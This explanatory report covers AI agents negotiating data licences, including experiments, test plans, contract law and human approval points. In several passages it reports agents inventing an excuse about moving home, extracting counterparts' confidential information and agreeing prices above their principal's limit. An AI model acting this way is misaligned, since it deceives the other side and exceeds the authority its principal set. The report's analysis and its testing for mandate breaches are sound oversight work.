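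Anthropic also asked employees to rank their results from all four versions, from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. The true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so the test was too small to show whether people can tell the difference.

Unlike a real principal, the employees could compare four results. The haulier would see one licence at €16,000 and would not know that another agent could have got €18,000 from the same buyer. Asking managers whether they are happy with their agent's deals is therefore a poor way to test the agent.

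Instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, it found no statistically significant effect, and buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

One agent in the market bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A data buyer's agent could likewise pay for records that the company already holds, unless the mandate lists them. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, claimed that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. That did no harm, but if the haulier's agent invented a detail about how many lorries the data cover, the buyer would be pricing data that don't exist.

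### The book exchange

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (24 September 2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Claude agents chatted briefly with the employees about their tastes, then tried to swap the books for ones their owners would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

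Clubic, a French technology site, reports the figures for a test with 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to ensure that everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. Anthropic calculated a score for the agents from Claude's ranking of the books. Being ruthless raised an agent's score by 0.02 points, while running on Opus rather than Haiku raised it by 0.12.

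The experiment varied how the agents bargained, but instructions also tell an agent what its principal wants. Clubic's inference that people gain more by choosing a powerful model than by polishing their instructions is therefore too broad. Anthropic separately tested how well agents understood what their principals wanted by having participants rank ten books themselves. The agent's ranking matched the participant's on about 27 of the 45 pairs (61%). Anthropic calls this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, but guessing would match 22 or 23 pairs (50%).

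An agent could therefore win the book at the top of its own list even if its owner didn't want it. The 0.12-point advantage measures success against Claude's list, not how much happier people were with their books. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. The haulier might gain more from spending a few more hours putting values on its preferences than from using a stronger model.

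Both experiments used one company's models on both sides, and that company sells the stronger model at a higher price. The participants were colleagues trading things of modest value. A map maker's agent would have more reason to bargain hard, and might run on a model that neither experiment included.

### A competition with one model and many instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, gave every agent the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to isolate the effect of instructions. They invited people to write the instructions for a negotiating agent and set every agent against every other. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a lease with several terms, and a job offer. The March 2025 version covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, reports that the version in the *Proceedings of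 the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000.

In the earlier version, another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive and competitive). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more, although dominance reduced the combined value of those deals to both sides.

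A warm agent can average less per deal than a cold one without being softer on price, because it may close difficult deals that the cold agent loses. Suppose ten buyers approach the haulier. A cold agent settles with six of them and gains €10,000 from each. A warm agent gets the same result from those six and also settles with three difficult buyers, gaining €4,000 from each. Its average gain per deal is only €8,000, but its total is €72,000 instead of €60,000. Vaccaro and colleagues' results could reflect this effect, softness on price, or both.

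The best all-round agent had instructions to reason step by step before bargaining. It had to clarify its role and goals, value each item, set a price range and a walk-away point, consider the other side's priorities, and compare strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created, the 93rd for value gained for itself, and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. Much of that preparation overlaps with what a good mandate contains.

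Classic bargaining theory, developed by studying people, predicts much of this: friendliness helps to reach a deal, assertiveness helps to win a larger share of it, and preparation helps with both. This is plausibly because language models learn from text that people wrote, and so respond to courtesy much as a person might. An agent that runs on the 1998 concession formula would not respond to courtesy, so the finding may not apply to rule-based agents. Some agents also got confidential information out of their counterparts, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a theory of AI negotiation has to account for such weaknesses.

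The competition also has limits. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who write friendly instructions may also write instructions that are better in other ways. Each pair of agents met without memory of earlier dealings, but the haulier may want to renew its licence with the same buyer next year. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models.

Dominance helped negotiators in this competition, whereas aggressive instructions had no clear effect in Anthropic's office market. The competition included far more negotiations, which made a small effect easier to detect, and its participants had time to refine their instructions. The difference between the models may also have contributed. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Anthropic's result came from one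 pair of Claude models, which isn't enough for the haulier to assume that style is irrelevant.

Language models are not always the strongest bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which Google DeepMind posted in March 2026, compares 216 people, several leading language models of the time, and Bayesian agents, statistical programs that update their estimates as evidence arrives. In games with several players, the Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. The people and the language models made similar gains to each other, but the models traded more cautiously.

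### Overspending and favouring the first offer

The most obvious fault in a buying agent is spending more than its principal allowed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examines this kind of risk by having language models haggle over the prices of real consumer products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, which appears to discuss the same study, describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

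The agent may have mistaken the buyer's limit for a target, an error that a hard limit in code would have caught. The transcript could still look successful because the agent haggled and the price came down.

Stanford HAI also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. That is much less than the difference of about an eighth in Anthropic's office market. On a €20,000 licence, 2% is €400 and an eighth is €2,500. The gap is possibly smaller for new consumer products because they have well-known prices, which limit how far a strong agent can push the price against a weak one. Neither a broken bicycle nor the haulier's data has a list price, so the larger figure may be the better guide to the haulier's risk, although neither test involved anything like a data licence.

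A different fault appears when an agent chooses between several partners. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. When customers' agents chose between Mexican restaurants or between building contractors, every model tested tended to favour the proposal that arrived first. If the map maker asks three hauliers for data, the one with the fastest connector could win the contract even if its offer is the worst. The order of datasets in a catalogue could matter for the same reason. Small changes to the simulated market's rules also altered the outcome, just as the rule about whose turn it was altered the haulier's price.

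These faults appeared in models from 2025 or earlier. Companies now use much stronger models (Clubic reports that OpenAI's personal agents run on GPT-6 Astra), which may well overspend less often. The haulier would have to test whether that is true for data licences.

### A test plan for a data-licence negotiator

The haulier needs a set of test cases, each with a mandate for its own agent and another for the buyer's. In some cases, no package should suit both sides, so the right result is no deal. The haulier should use some cases to improve the agent's instructions and keep the rest for the final test. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly tested participants' agents on a negotiation the participants had not seen. The test system must not be able to publish offers or send agreements to real connectors.

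The easiest test to run comes before any bargaining. The managers rank ten priced packages from best to worst, and the agent ranks the same ten using only its mandate. Because the mandate puts a price on each preference, the agent should order far more than 61% of pairs the way the managers do. Every mismatch comes from either something the managers left out of the mandate or something the agent misread.

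**Replaying past deals** reveals terms that people insisted on without writing them into a policy. Suppose the haulier sold a month of averages last year after two weeks of emails. To replay the deal, the haulier gives the agent the managers' limits from that time, but not the result, and has a second model play the buyer. Somebody has to reconstruct the buyer's limits from the emails rather than reuse the buyer's replies, because those replies answer offers that the agent may never make. If the agent then gives up a right to inspect the buyer's systems that the managers had fought for, the mandate is incomplete. A better price than last year's is weak evidence that the agent negotiates well, since the reconstructed buyer may be easier to bargain with than the real one.

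**Counting breaches of the mandate** shows whether the agent stays within its limits under pressure. The haulier should count both the breaches the agent attempted and those that its hard-coded limits failed to block. If it counts only the latter, it can miss a model that often attempts breaches and may then break limits that code can't check. The count should include false statements about the data and any message that discloses the haulier's lowest price. One test case should repeat the iPhone problem from the seller's side, with a haulier's minimum of €10,000, a buyer who never offers more than €8,000, and a long, friendly conversation.

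**Comparing the gain with the best available** reveals whether the agent is bad at finding packages or bad at bargaining over the price. Take the depot licence, where the best package was ten-minute data without training rights and the two companies could share a gain of €20,000. Two disappointing deals might look like this:

| | Hourly data for €10,000 | Ten-minute data for €12,000 |
|---|---|---|
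| Haulier's gain | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| Buyer's gain | €5,000 | €18,000 |
| Share of the best joint gain | 50% | 100% |

The agent that sold hourly data divided the gain equally but missed the better package, so it needs a better way to search. The agent that sold ten-minute data found the better package but then gave most of the gain away, so it needs a better rule for making concessions. A tester who looked only at the haulier's gain could not tell these two faults apart.

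**Swapping the opponent's model** shows how much the agent's results depend on its opponent. The haulier should run the same cases against a weaker model, a stronger one, a rule-based agent that holds out until its deadline, and a few people. The test should include people because models are imperfect substitutes for them. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people's satisfaction with a negotiation and agents' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. Suppose the haulier gains an average of €10,000 per licence against an equally capable model and €7,500 against a stronger one. An upgrade to its own agent that restored the €10,000 would be worth up to €2,500 per licence with buyers who use the stronger model. A vendor that demonstrates its agent only against a weaker model leaves out this comparison.

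The haulier can test for first-offer bias by giving its agent the same three buyers' offers in all six possible orders. The agent should choose the same offer each time. The haulier can also start some test negotiations by giving the agent an acceptable but poor offer, to see whether it asks for more before agreeing.

Repeating each run shows how much of a good result was due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winner consistently, but that is too few to rule out rare breaches. To be reasonably confident that its agent breaks its mandate in fewer than one negotiation in a thousand, the haulier needs about 3,000 independent runs without a breach. It should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, because both of Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model can affect results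 more than instructions about style do.

Data licences need one more test than goods like a chair or a bicycle, because two agents can accept the same ban on training and interpret it differently. After they settle, the haulier can ask each agent separately whether the terms permit uses such as nightly updates to speed estimates, or checking a model that the buyer trained on other data. If their answers differ, the definition of training needs to be more precise.

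## When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

Suppose the haulier's tested agent and the map maker's agent accept the same terms for the depot licence at ten in the morning, and the data start to flow a minute later. At noon a manager reads the terms and wants to withdraw. Whether she can depends on contract law and on what the two companies agreed beforehand.

Because an AI agent has no legal personality, the law generally treats its acceptance as an act of the company that uses it. The company has a weak argument if it objects only that the agent exceeded its mandate, because the other party never saw the mandate. Similarly, a human sales manager who ignores a private price floor can often bind the employer if the employer let customers believe that the manager had authority.

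### Acceptance, delivery and an unsigned contract

According to Turkmayali's account of the NEC demonstration, it was up to the companies to conclude any binding contract. Such a statement helps keep the companies unbound only if they act consistently with it. Courts in many countries decide whether parties have agreed by what a reasonable outsider would conclude from their words and actions. If the two systems have exchanged acceptance, the haulier has released the data and the buyer has paid, an outsider would probably conclude that the companies have a deal.

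The UK Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2010, *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller*. RTS was building packaging machinery for Müller. Their draft contract was not to take effect until both had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. But they had agreed the important terms, and RTS carried on with the work. The court held that they had a binding contract and had waived the signature requirement by their conduct. A haulier that doesn't want to be bound therefore has to withhold its data as well as its signature.

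The haulier's published offer may also legally be only an invitation to make offers. In its remarks on the Electronic Communications Convention, a treaty on international contracts, the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL) explains that a proposal open to anyone who uses a system is normally such an invitation, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. If that rule covers a data-space catalogue, the buyer's request is the legal offer and the haulier's agreement message accepts it.

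However, the haulier may publish revised terms that only one buyer can see, as haggling through the Eclipse connector practically requires. Those terms are addressed to a specific party, so they may be a true offer, which the buyer accepts by requesting it. The haulier would then be bound one message earlier than it expected. It can reduce this risk by stating in the offer that it does not intend to be bound until a person approves.

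### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law for such cases in July 2024. It is a template for legislation and has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for lawmakers. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not its output is predictable, so it applies to both rule-based agents and language models.

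Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 6 extends this protection to terms in computer code. An ODRL policy could therefore contain binding terms even if no manager at the haulage company can read it.

Article 7 determines whose act the acceptance was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out. Courts may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the haulier rents its agent from a software company, the acceptance is still probably the haulier's, although the haulier may have a separate claim against the company. The haulier can't disown the acceptance just because the result was unexpected.

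Article 8 gives the haulier a narrow exception. The buyer may not rely on an action that the haulier could not reasonably have expected if the buyer knew, or should have known, that the haulier did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. Article 8 is optional for countries that enact the Model Law, because some participants in the drafting thought existing law could handle unexpected results and feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

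It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of which states have adopted its conventions and model laws, dated 1 September, has no column for this one. A state may still have adopted it, because UNCITRAL also keeps a separate status table for each text. Adoption of related texts has been uneven. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024, but Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* notes that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's later model laws on electronic commerce. The haulier therefore cannot safely assume that the 2024 Model Law governs its contract.

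### Section 14 of the US Act

Most U.S. states already have a comparable rule on contract formation. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms (quoted from Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes, Sec. 325L.14*, 2025). The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from people programming and using the machine.

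According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Act. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that it applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Two companies that have joined a data space and connected their software have probably agreed to that.

The Act leaves the contract's terms and the effect of mistakes to ordinary law, where AI agents cause more difficulty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that assent, notice and intent become much harder to apply when an AI system acts within broad limits set by its principal. Section 14 largely answers this concern when the only question is whether a contract can exist without human review. It helps little when a party pleads mistake, because courts then often ask what the other party knew, and neither party's staff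 may have been watching the negotiation.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that set prices without human involvement.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update all the systems that depended on them. As a result, Quoine's program, which normally placed orders based on prices at other exchanges, stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program lacked the data it needed to calculate a price. Its programmer had set a fallback price for this situation of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate.

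The shortage of orders also led Quoine's platform to calculate that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

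The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible, but it argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority answered that the buyers had, at most, wrongly assumed that the exchange would produce prices close to the market rate, which was not a mistake about any term of the trades.

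The majority also looked to the programmer's knowledge, because the programs always produced the same output from the same input. It asked whether he had known, at any time between writing the program and the trades, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. The court accepted that he had not. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

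The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model, because programmers do not write the model's individual decisions. For example, if the map maker's agent wrote in its log that the haulier had probably underpriced the training rights, it is unclear whether the map maker would count as knowing this. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on a party's state of mind to the Model Law, but left the question to judges.

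### The mistyped training cost

The haulier in the earlier example sold ten-minute data with training rights for €25,000 because someone had entered the cost of those rights wrongly. Under the reasoning in *Quoine*, this contract would almost certainly stand. The haulier's agent offered training rights and the buyer's agent accepted them, so neither side was mistaken about the terms. The haulier was wrong only about its own costs. The buyer also had much less reason for suspicion than B2C2 did, since it could not see those costs and €25,000 was not an absurd price.

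Other legal systems may treat mistakes differently. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop undo a sale after faulty software changed the price of a laptop from €2,650 to €245. That error changed the price the customer saw, but a seller usually cannot undo a sale because of a wrong figure in its private calculation, so the haulier would probably lose in Germany too.

The haulier and the buyer could agree on their own rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies can use without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL are developing the terms together, but ELI has not yet adopted the draft. Under these terms, the parties can agree that an "unexpected outcome" will not bind the company whose agent caused it,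 and the draft offers three alternative definitions of that phrase.

The table applies these rules to the typing error, and to a different case in which the agent grants training rights against its instructions:

| Rule | Mistyped cost | Agent disobeys its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* | Contract stands | Stands unless someone on the buyer's side knew of the mistake |
| Model Law, article 8 | Stands, because the buyer had no reason to know | Buyer can't rely on it if it should have known and the haulier could not have expected it |
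| ELI draft: outside the limits in the companies' contract | Stands, unless that contract rules out training | Same |
| ELI draft: not reasonable to expect | Probably stands | Uncertain |
| ELI draft: departs from the user's own settings | Stands, because the agent followed them | Haulier can escape |

The last definition protects the haulier best when its agent disobeys, but it is risky for the buyer, who cannot see the agent's settings. A buyer who accepts it should insist on prompt notice, which one version of the draft terms requires. Under that version, a company that fails to give prompt notice remains bound.

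Speed matters even without such a clause. Under the doctrine of ratification, a company can become bound by an unauthorised act if it learns what happened and then behaves as though it approves. A paper by the AAA, as reported by Forkast, warns that ratification could bind companies to deals their agents made outside their intended limits. If the haulier's managers discover that the agent disobeyed but keep the €25,000, the haulier is more likely to be bound. They should object in writing at once and stop any further transfer.

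### Limits on terms under the Data Act and the GDPR

Even if the contract stands, a court may refuse to enforce some of its terms. Under article 13 of the EU's Data Act, an unfair term about data access, data use or related liability does not bind a business if another business unilaterally imposed it. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025.

A term counts as imposed if one party supplied it and the other tried to negotiate but could not influence it. The party that supplied it must prove that it did not impose the term. If a haulier's connector answers every counter-offer with its own published policy, the connector's log would be evidence that the buyer tried to negotiate and could not change the term. A log of real bargaining over the term would help the haulier.

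The term must also be unfair. Some terms are always unfair, including one that gives the party that imposed it the exclusive right to interpret the contract. If the haulier reserves the right to decide alone whether nightly updates to a route planner count as "training", the buyer may be able to ignore that term. But Article 13 does not let a court decide whether the price was adequate for the data, so the haulier could not use it to undo its typing error.

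The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data about identifiable people, and a lorry's trace is often also a trace of its driver. When it is, both companies need a lawful basis for their processing and must respect limits on its purpose. They must also give the drivers the required information and answer requests such as those for access or erasure. Their agents can agree which company does this work, but they cannot waive the drivers' rights. The Model Law would not change this, because it does not affect data protection law.

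Whether the GDPR applies can depend on the level of detail in the data. Hourly averages over many lorries probably contain no personal data, but a one-minute average on a quiet road may describe a single driver. An agent that trades finer detail for a higher price can therefore bring the deal under the GDPR during a negotiation. The minimum of ten lorries per average should be a hard limit at every level of detail.

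The legal definition of personal data has also been changing. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data in which codes replace names may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. The organisation that collects the data must still inform the people it describes about who will receive it. Two months later, in its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the Data Act, including a similar change to the definition of personal data. The haulier should check the current versions of both laws before it writes its mandate.

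### A clause that reserves the final commitment

The two companies can avoid many of these disputes by signing a framework contract before their agents begin negotiating. This contract sets the conditions for all their later deals and can require a person to approve each one. The Model Law allows this. Article 5 prevents a court from denying effect to a contract solely because no person was involved, but a court can still do so on other grounds, and UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of a contractual requirement that a person be involved.

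The clause could read like this, although a lawyer should adapt it to the law that governs the contract:

> Messages between the parties' automated systems only record proposed terms, even if a protocol calls them an acceptance, an agreement or a finalisation. A contract exists only when the person named in Annex A for each party has signed the same complete text and each party has received the other's signature. Until then, neither party may deliver, use or pay for the data, and doing so does not count as approval. Proposed terms lapse after ten working days without both signatures. Only a document signed by the people named in Annex A can change or waive this clause. Between the parties, this clause takes priority over platform rules and the other terms of this contract.

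People with authority to bind each company must sign the framework contract themselves. If the agents accepted it for them, the companies could dispute whether the clause itself was binding.

The second paragraph requires the complete text because an offer's identifier does not guarantee its contents. The named people must also control their own signatures. If the haulier's agent can use the director's signing key, it can give the approval that the clause was meant to reserve for her. Annex A should also name deputies, or good deals will lapse when the director is away.

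The software has to match the third paragraph, so the haulier should set its connector to block the transfer until both signatures are on record, wherever in the message exchange it places the approval. If the companies let several deals go ahead unsigned, a court might decide, as in the Müller case, that they had abandoned the signature requirement.

The fifth paragraph deals with conflicts between the clause and other rules. A data space's rules may treat the protocol's messages as binding, so the haulier should check whether members may agree otherwise. The ELI draft has no term that makes a person's approval a condition, and in one term the parties promise not to challenge a contract solely because no person supervised the system. That term still allows challenges based on the rest of the contract, so it is probably compatible with the approval clause, but giving the approval clause priority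 removes the doubt.

The framework contract should make confidentiality binding before anyone approves a deal, because the agents may exchange samples or reveal which roads matter to a customer while they negotiate. In some countries, such as Germany, a company can also be required to cover the other side's wasted expenses if it led that side to count on a deal and then withdrew without good reason. The framework contract should therefore state that either company may refuse to approve the deal, and that each bears its own costs if either refuses.

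## Choosing the point of human approval

The approval clause requires a person on each side to sign every deal, but the companies could choose another arrangement. The haulier could have a manager approve only the mandate, read every offer before it goes out, or review only unusual deals. It could also let the agents conclude the deal and withhold the data until someone has reviewed the terms. Each option makes the process wait at a different message and leaves the manager liable to miss different mistakes.

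### Five places to put a person

The table uses the Dataspace Protocol's states. For example, a connector waiting in REQUESTED has acknowledged a request and sends nothing more until a person agrees.

| Approval point | Where the haulier (provider) waits | Where the buyer (consumer) waits | What a person can still stop | Cost in time | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate only | Nowhere | Nowhere | A kind of deal, but no particular deal | Some hours per mandate, none per deal | Mistakes in the mandate, and bad deals that satisfy it |
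| Every outgoing offer | REQUESTED, before each contract offer | Before the opening request, then in OFFERED before each new one | A concession the other side has not yet seen | One wait per offer | The agent's acceptance of the other side's offer |
| The settled terms | REQUESTED or ACCEPTED, before the agreement | OFFERED, before "accepted"; for an unchanged published offer, before the request | The whole deal | One wait per deal | Whatever the reviewer misses |
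| Exceptions only | As for settled terms, if the deal is unusual | As for settled terms, if the deal is unusual | Unusual deals | One wait per unusual deal | Bad deals that look ordinary |
| The start of the transfer | VERIFIED, before "finalized" | FINALIZED, before it fetches the data | The movement of data, but perhaps not the contract | One wait per deal | A duty to deliver or pay, and repeat downloads |

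Approving only the mandate lets the agents work at full speed, but the manager has to judge deals that do not exist yet.

Approving every outgoing offer leaves a gap, because an acceptance is not an offer and the agent can send it without approval. In the exchange over eighteen months, a manager at the map maker who approved only requests would have approved €42,000 and bought at €49,000, because her agent replied "accepted" to the haulier's counter-offer. The haulier has the same gap when its agent finds a request acceptable and answers directly with the agreement. Approving every offer is also slow. If each side sends five offers and each offer waits three working hours for a manager, the negotiation takes 30 working hours instead of minutes.

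A manager who approves the settled terms waits only once and sees the whole package, including combinations of terms that nobody would notice when reviewing each offer separately. But the two companies cannot both do this check at the same message.

### The buyer's last chance comes earlier

Once the buyer has sent "accepted", the haulier decides whether there is an agreement. The buyer can still stop the negotiation from reaching FINALIZED by refusing to verify the agreement when it arrives, but a contract may already exist by then.

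Catena-X's *How to Conclude Data Exchange Contracts* (2024) sets out when each side becomes bound in the car industry's data space, under German law. The provider's published proposal is an invitation to make an offer. The consumer's request is a binding offer, and the contract exists once the provider's connector has delivered its acceptance. The map maker is the consumer, so its manager has to approve before its connector sends the request. The haulier is the provider, and its manager can wait until just before its connector sends the acceptance. Under German law, an offer normally binds a company for as long as it could expect an answer, so a termination message sent an hour after the request may end the negotiation but leave the map maker bound by its offer.

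The difference lets the haulier leave the buyer waiting at €20,000 for a week while it looks for someone who will pay €25,000. A buyer should therefore state in its terms when its offer lapses.

The companies can avoid the problem by signing a contract elsewhere and using their connectors only to carry it out. Catena-X allows this, and requires the provider's proposal to refer to any additional terms the parties agreed outside the data space. Both managers can then approve the contract before the connectors exchange any messages.

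In Lee and Lee's tests, the Eclipse software automatically answered every matching request with an agreement. If the connector does this, the haulier's manager has to approve the terms before the agent publishes them, unless the haulier adds a pause before the agreement.

### Making the connector wait

The protocol has no state for a deal that is under review. While the haulier's manager reads the terms, the buyer's connector shows REQUESTED or ACCEPTED, just as it would if the haulier's software had failed. A buyer's agent with a ten-minute deadline may end the negotiation. Each company should tell the other how long its approvals take, and the agents' deadlines should allow for that time.

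Some connector software also makes it awkward to wait for human approval. In dataLOFT's design, the contract service can only accept or reject, and a rejection ends the negotiation. The service therefore has to delay its answer until a manager decides, and the haulier should test whether the connection survives a day's delay.

A signature on the finished agreement does not prove that a person has seen it. In the fourth edition of IDSA's reference architecture, the provider's connector signs the agreement, so a record of human approval needs a signature that the connector cannot produce.

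The start of the transfer is the last point at which a manager can stop the data from leaving. To wait for approval until then, IDSA's rules require the haulier to withhold the "finalized" event and keep the negotiation in the VERIFIED state. If the contract already binds the haulier, refusing to deliver may be a breach. The buyer can choose not to collect the data but may still owe the price. One approval can also release more data than the manager expects, because Catena-X lets a consumer download the data several times with the same access token. If the haulier updates the file every month, a manager who approved the January data may also have released the February data.

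### What the organisations have chosen

IDSA's publications differ on when a person should give approval. In Turkmayali's summary of the position paper, a person approves the final agreement, once the terms are settled. The summary also includes a "trust formula", in which the policy engine authorises an action and a human steward remains accountable. A steward who approved only the mandate would satisfy that formula, since someone can be accountable for a deal without having seen it.

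A chapter of IDSA's Rulebook describes agents that negotiate access when they need it and agree usage contracts through the protocol. In this design, people get involved when a data space's rules require an organisation to join first, or when the provider does not support direct negotiation. Neither condition depends on how much harm the deal could do. The chapter mentions a contract that the parties have "negotiated and approved", but does not specify who approves it. It also describes agents that only use the access given by contracts that organisations agreed beforehand.

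The two documents may not conflict, because the position paper recommends a role for an agent and the Rulebook describes what the technology can do. Steinbuss and colleagues reserve "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice elsewhere in the Rulebook, but the chapter on agents applies neither word to human approval. The position paper's task force is contributing to that chapter, so a later edition may settle the matter.

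Dataspace Builder, a practitioners' site, is similarly split. Its *AI Agents and Dataspaces* calls human oversight "essential" for approving contracts but gives no evidence. In its *Data Sharing Lifecycle*, the provider's connector checks the consumer's credentials against its policies and establishes an agreement if they pass. No person appears in those steps, although one may have approved the policies.

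NEC seems at first to have moved away from having people approve the final agreement. Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology's *Adoption of “Inter-AI cooperative fundamental technology” in NEDO business* (2019) describes a plan by NEC and its partners for agents that would search hundreds or thousands of companies for trading partners, acceptable prices and delivery dates. People would make the final decision on each agreement. Seven months later, NEC's *Industrial Internet Consortium approves Testbed of Negotiation Automation Platform* (2019) kept that arrangement and listed the automation of important decisions among the unresolved questions. For its later procurement service, however, NEC counts agreements reached without its procurement staff.

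But the projects automate different decisions. The 2019 agents would have found new partners, whereas the later service adjusts dates and quantities on orders a company has already placed. It is reasonable for a person to decide whether to buy from a supplier and leave the delivery date to software. The map maker and the haulier are closer to the 2019 case when they first trade, and to the later one when they renew a licence on nearly the same terms.

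ASCS comes closest to approval by exception. It is designed so that the system can move a negotiation from OFFERED to ACCEPTED automatically if the offer meets preset criteria, and ask a user to confirm when necessary. Acceptance is the buyer's last decision before the provider issues an agreement, so the criteria need as much care as a manager's review would. Catena-X also planned to let participants set conditions for automatic acceptance.

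### Anthropic's reported work on consulting the user

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, the company is considering how often an agent should ask for human guidance during a negotiation. It has also looked at giving agents digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions, the user's objectives, and the rules the agent must follow.

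Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares such a document to a mandate under the French Civil Code, which forbids a human representative to exceed the powers granted. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares it to a power of attorney. Realtid also reports that Anthropic's researchers think agents may need certification, much as regulators license brokers, and tests of whether they have understood their clients. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report for Anthropic's plans, so they do not confirm one another. Anthropic declined to comment. None of the articles gives a rule for when an agent should stop and ask.

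A signed document would help the other side more than it would help the agent's own principal. The haulier could learn from it that the map maker's agent may accept terms without human approval. None of the six elements in IDSA's proposed credential includes this information. But the map maker would still not know whether a particular acceptance was wise.

The document could also reveal too much. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes an EU digital wallet that could hold proof of an agent's spending cap, how long its authority lasts and what it may do. Rida writes mainly about consumers, whose agents book or buy at listed prices. In a negotiation, though, a buyer that reveals its cap shows the haulier how much to ask for. The document should therefore state whether the agent may accept an offer and give at most a loose outer limit, while the buyer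 keeps its real maximum in the private mandate.

Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's updated use policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions that affect individuals' rights and wellbeing. Agreeing to a licence for road averages is probably not such a decision, but using drivers' traces to decide whom to dismiss would be much closer to one.

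### Speed, small stakes and empty approvals

Speed is the obvious reason to remove human sign-off. If two agents agree on terms in 80 seconds but a manager takes a day to approve them, the agents have saved the managers some work but hardly shortened the wait for a deal. A day's delay matters little for many data licences. On a twelve-month licence at €40,000, a day's use is worth about €110, and the companies lose even less if the licence starts and ends a day later.

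A buyer that wants the next two hours of traffic data because a motorway has just closed cannot wait for a person to approve the deal. The companies can instead have people approve the price, permitted uses and format in advance, and let the agents buy within those terms when a road closes.

Small stakes are a better argument. A review is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm:

```
chance the deal is bad × chance the reviewer notices × loss avoided
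    > cost of the review
```

Suppose 2% of deals are bad, and a manager catches four out of five of them by spending half an hour reviewing each deal, at a cost of €40 per review. If a bad deal would lose €500, each review saves an average of €8 and isn't worth doing. If a bad deal would lose €100,000, each review saves an average of €1,600, well above its cost.

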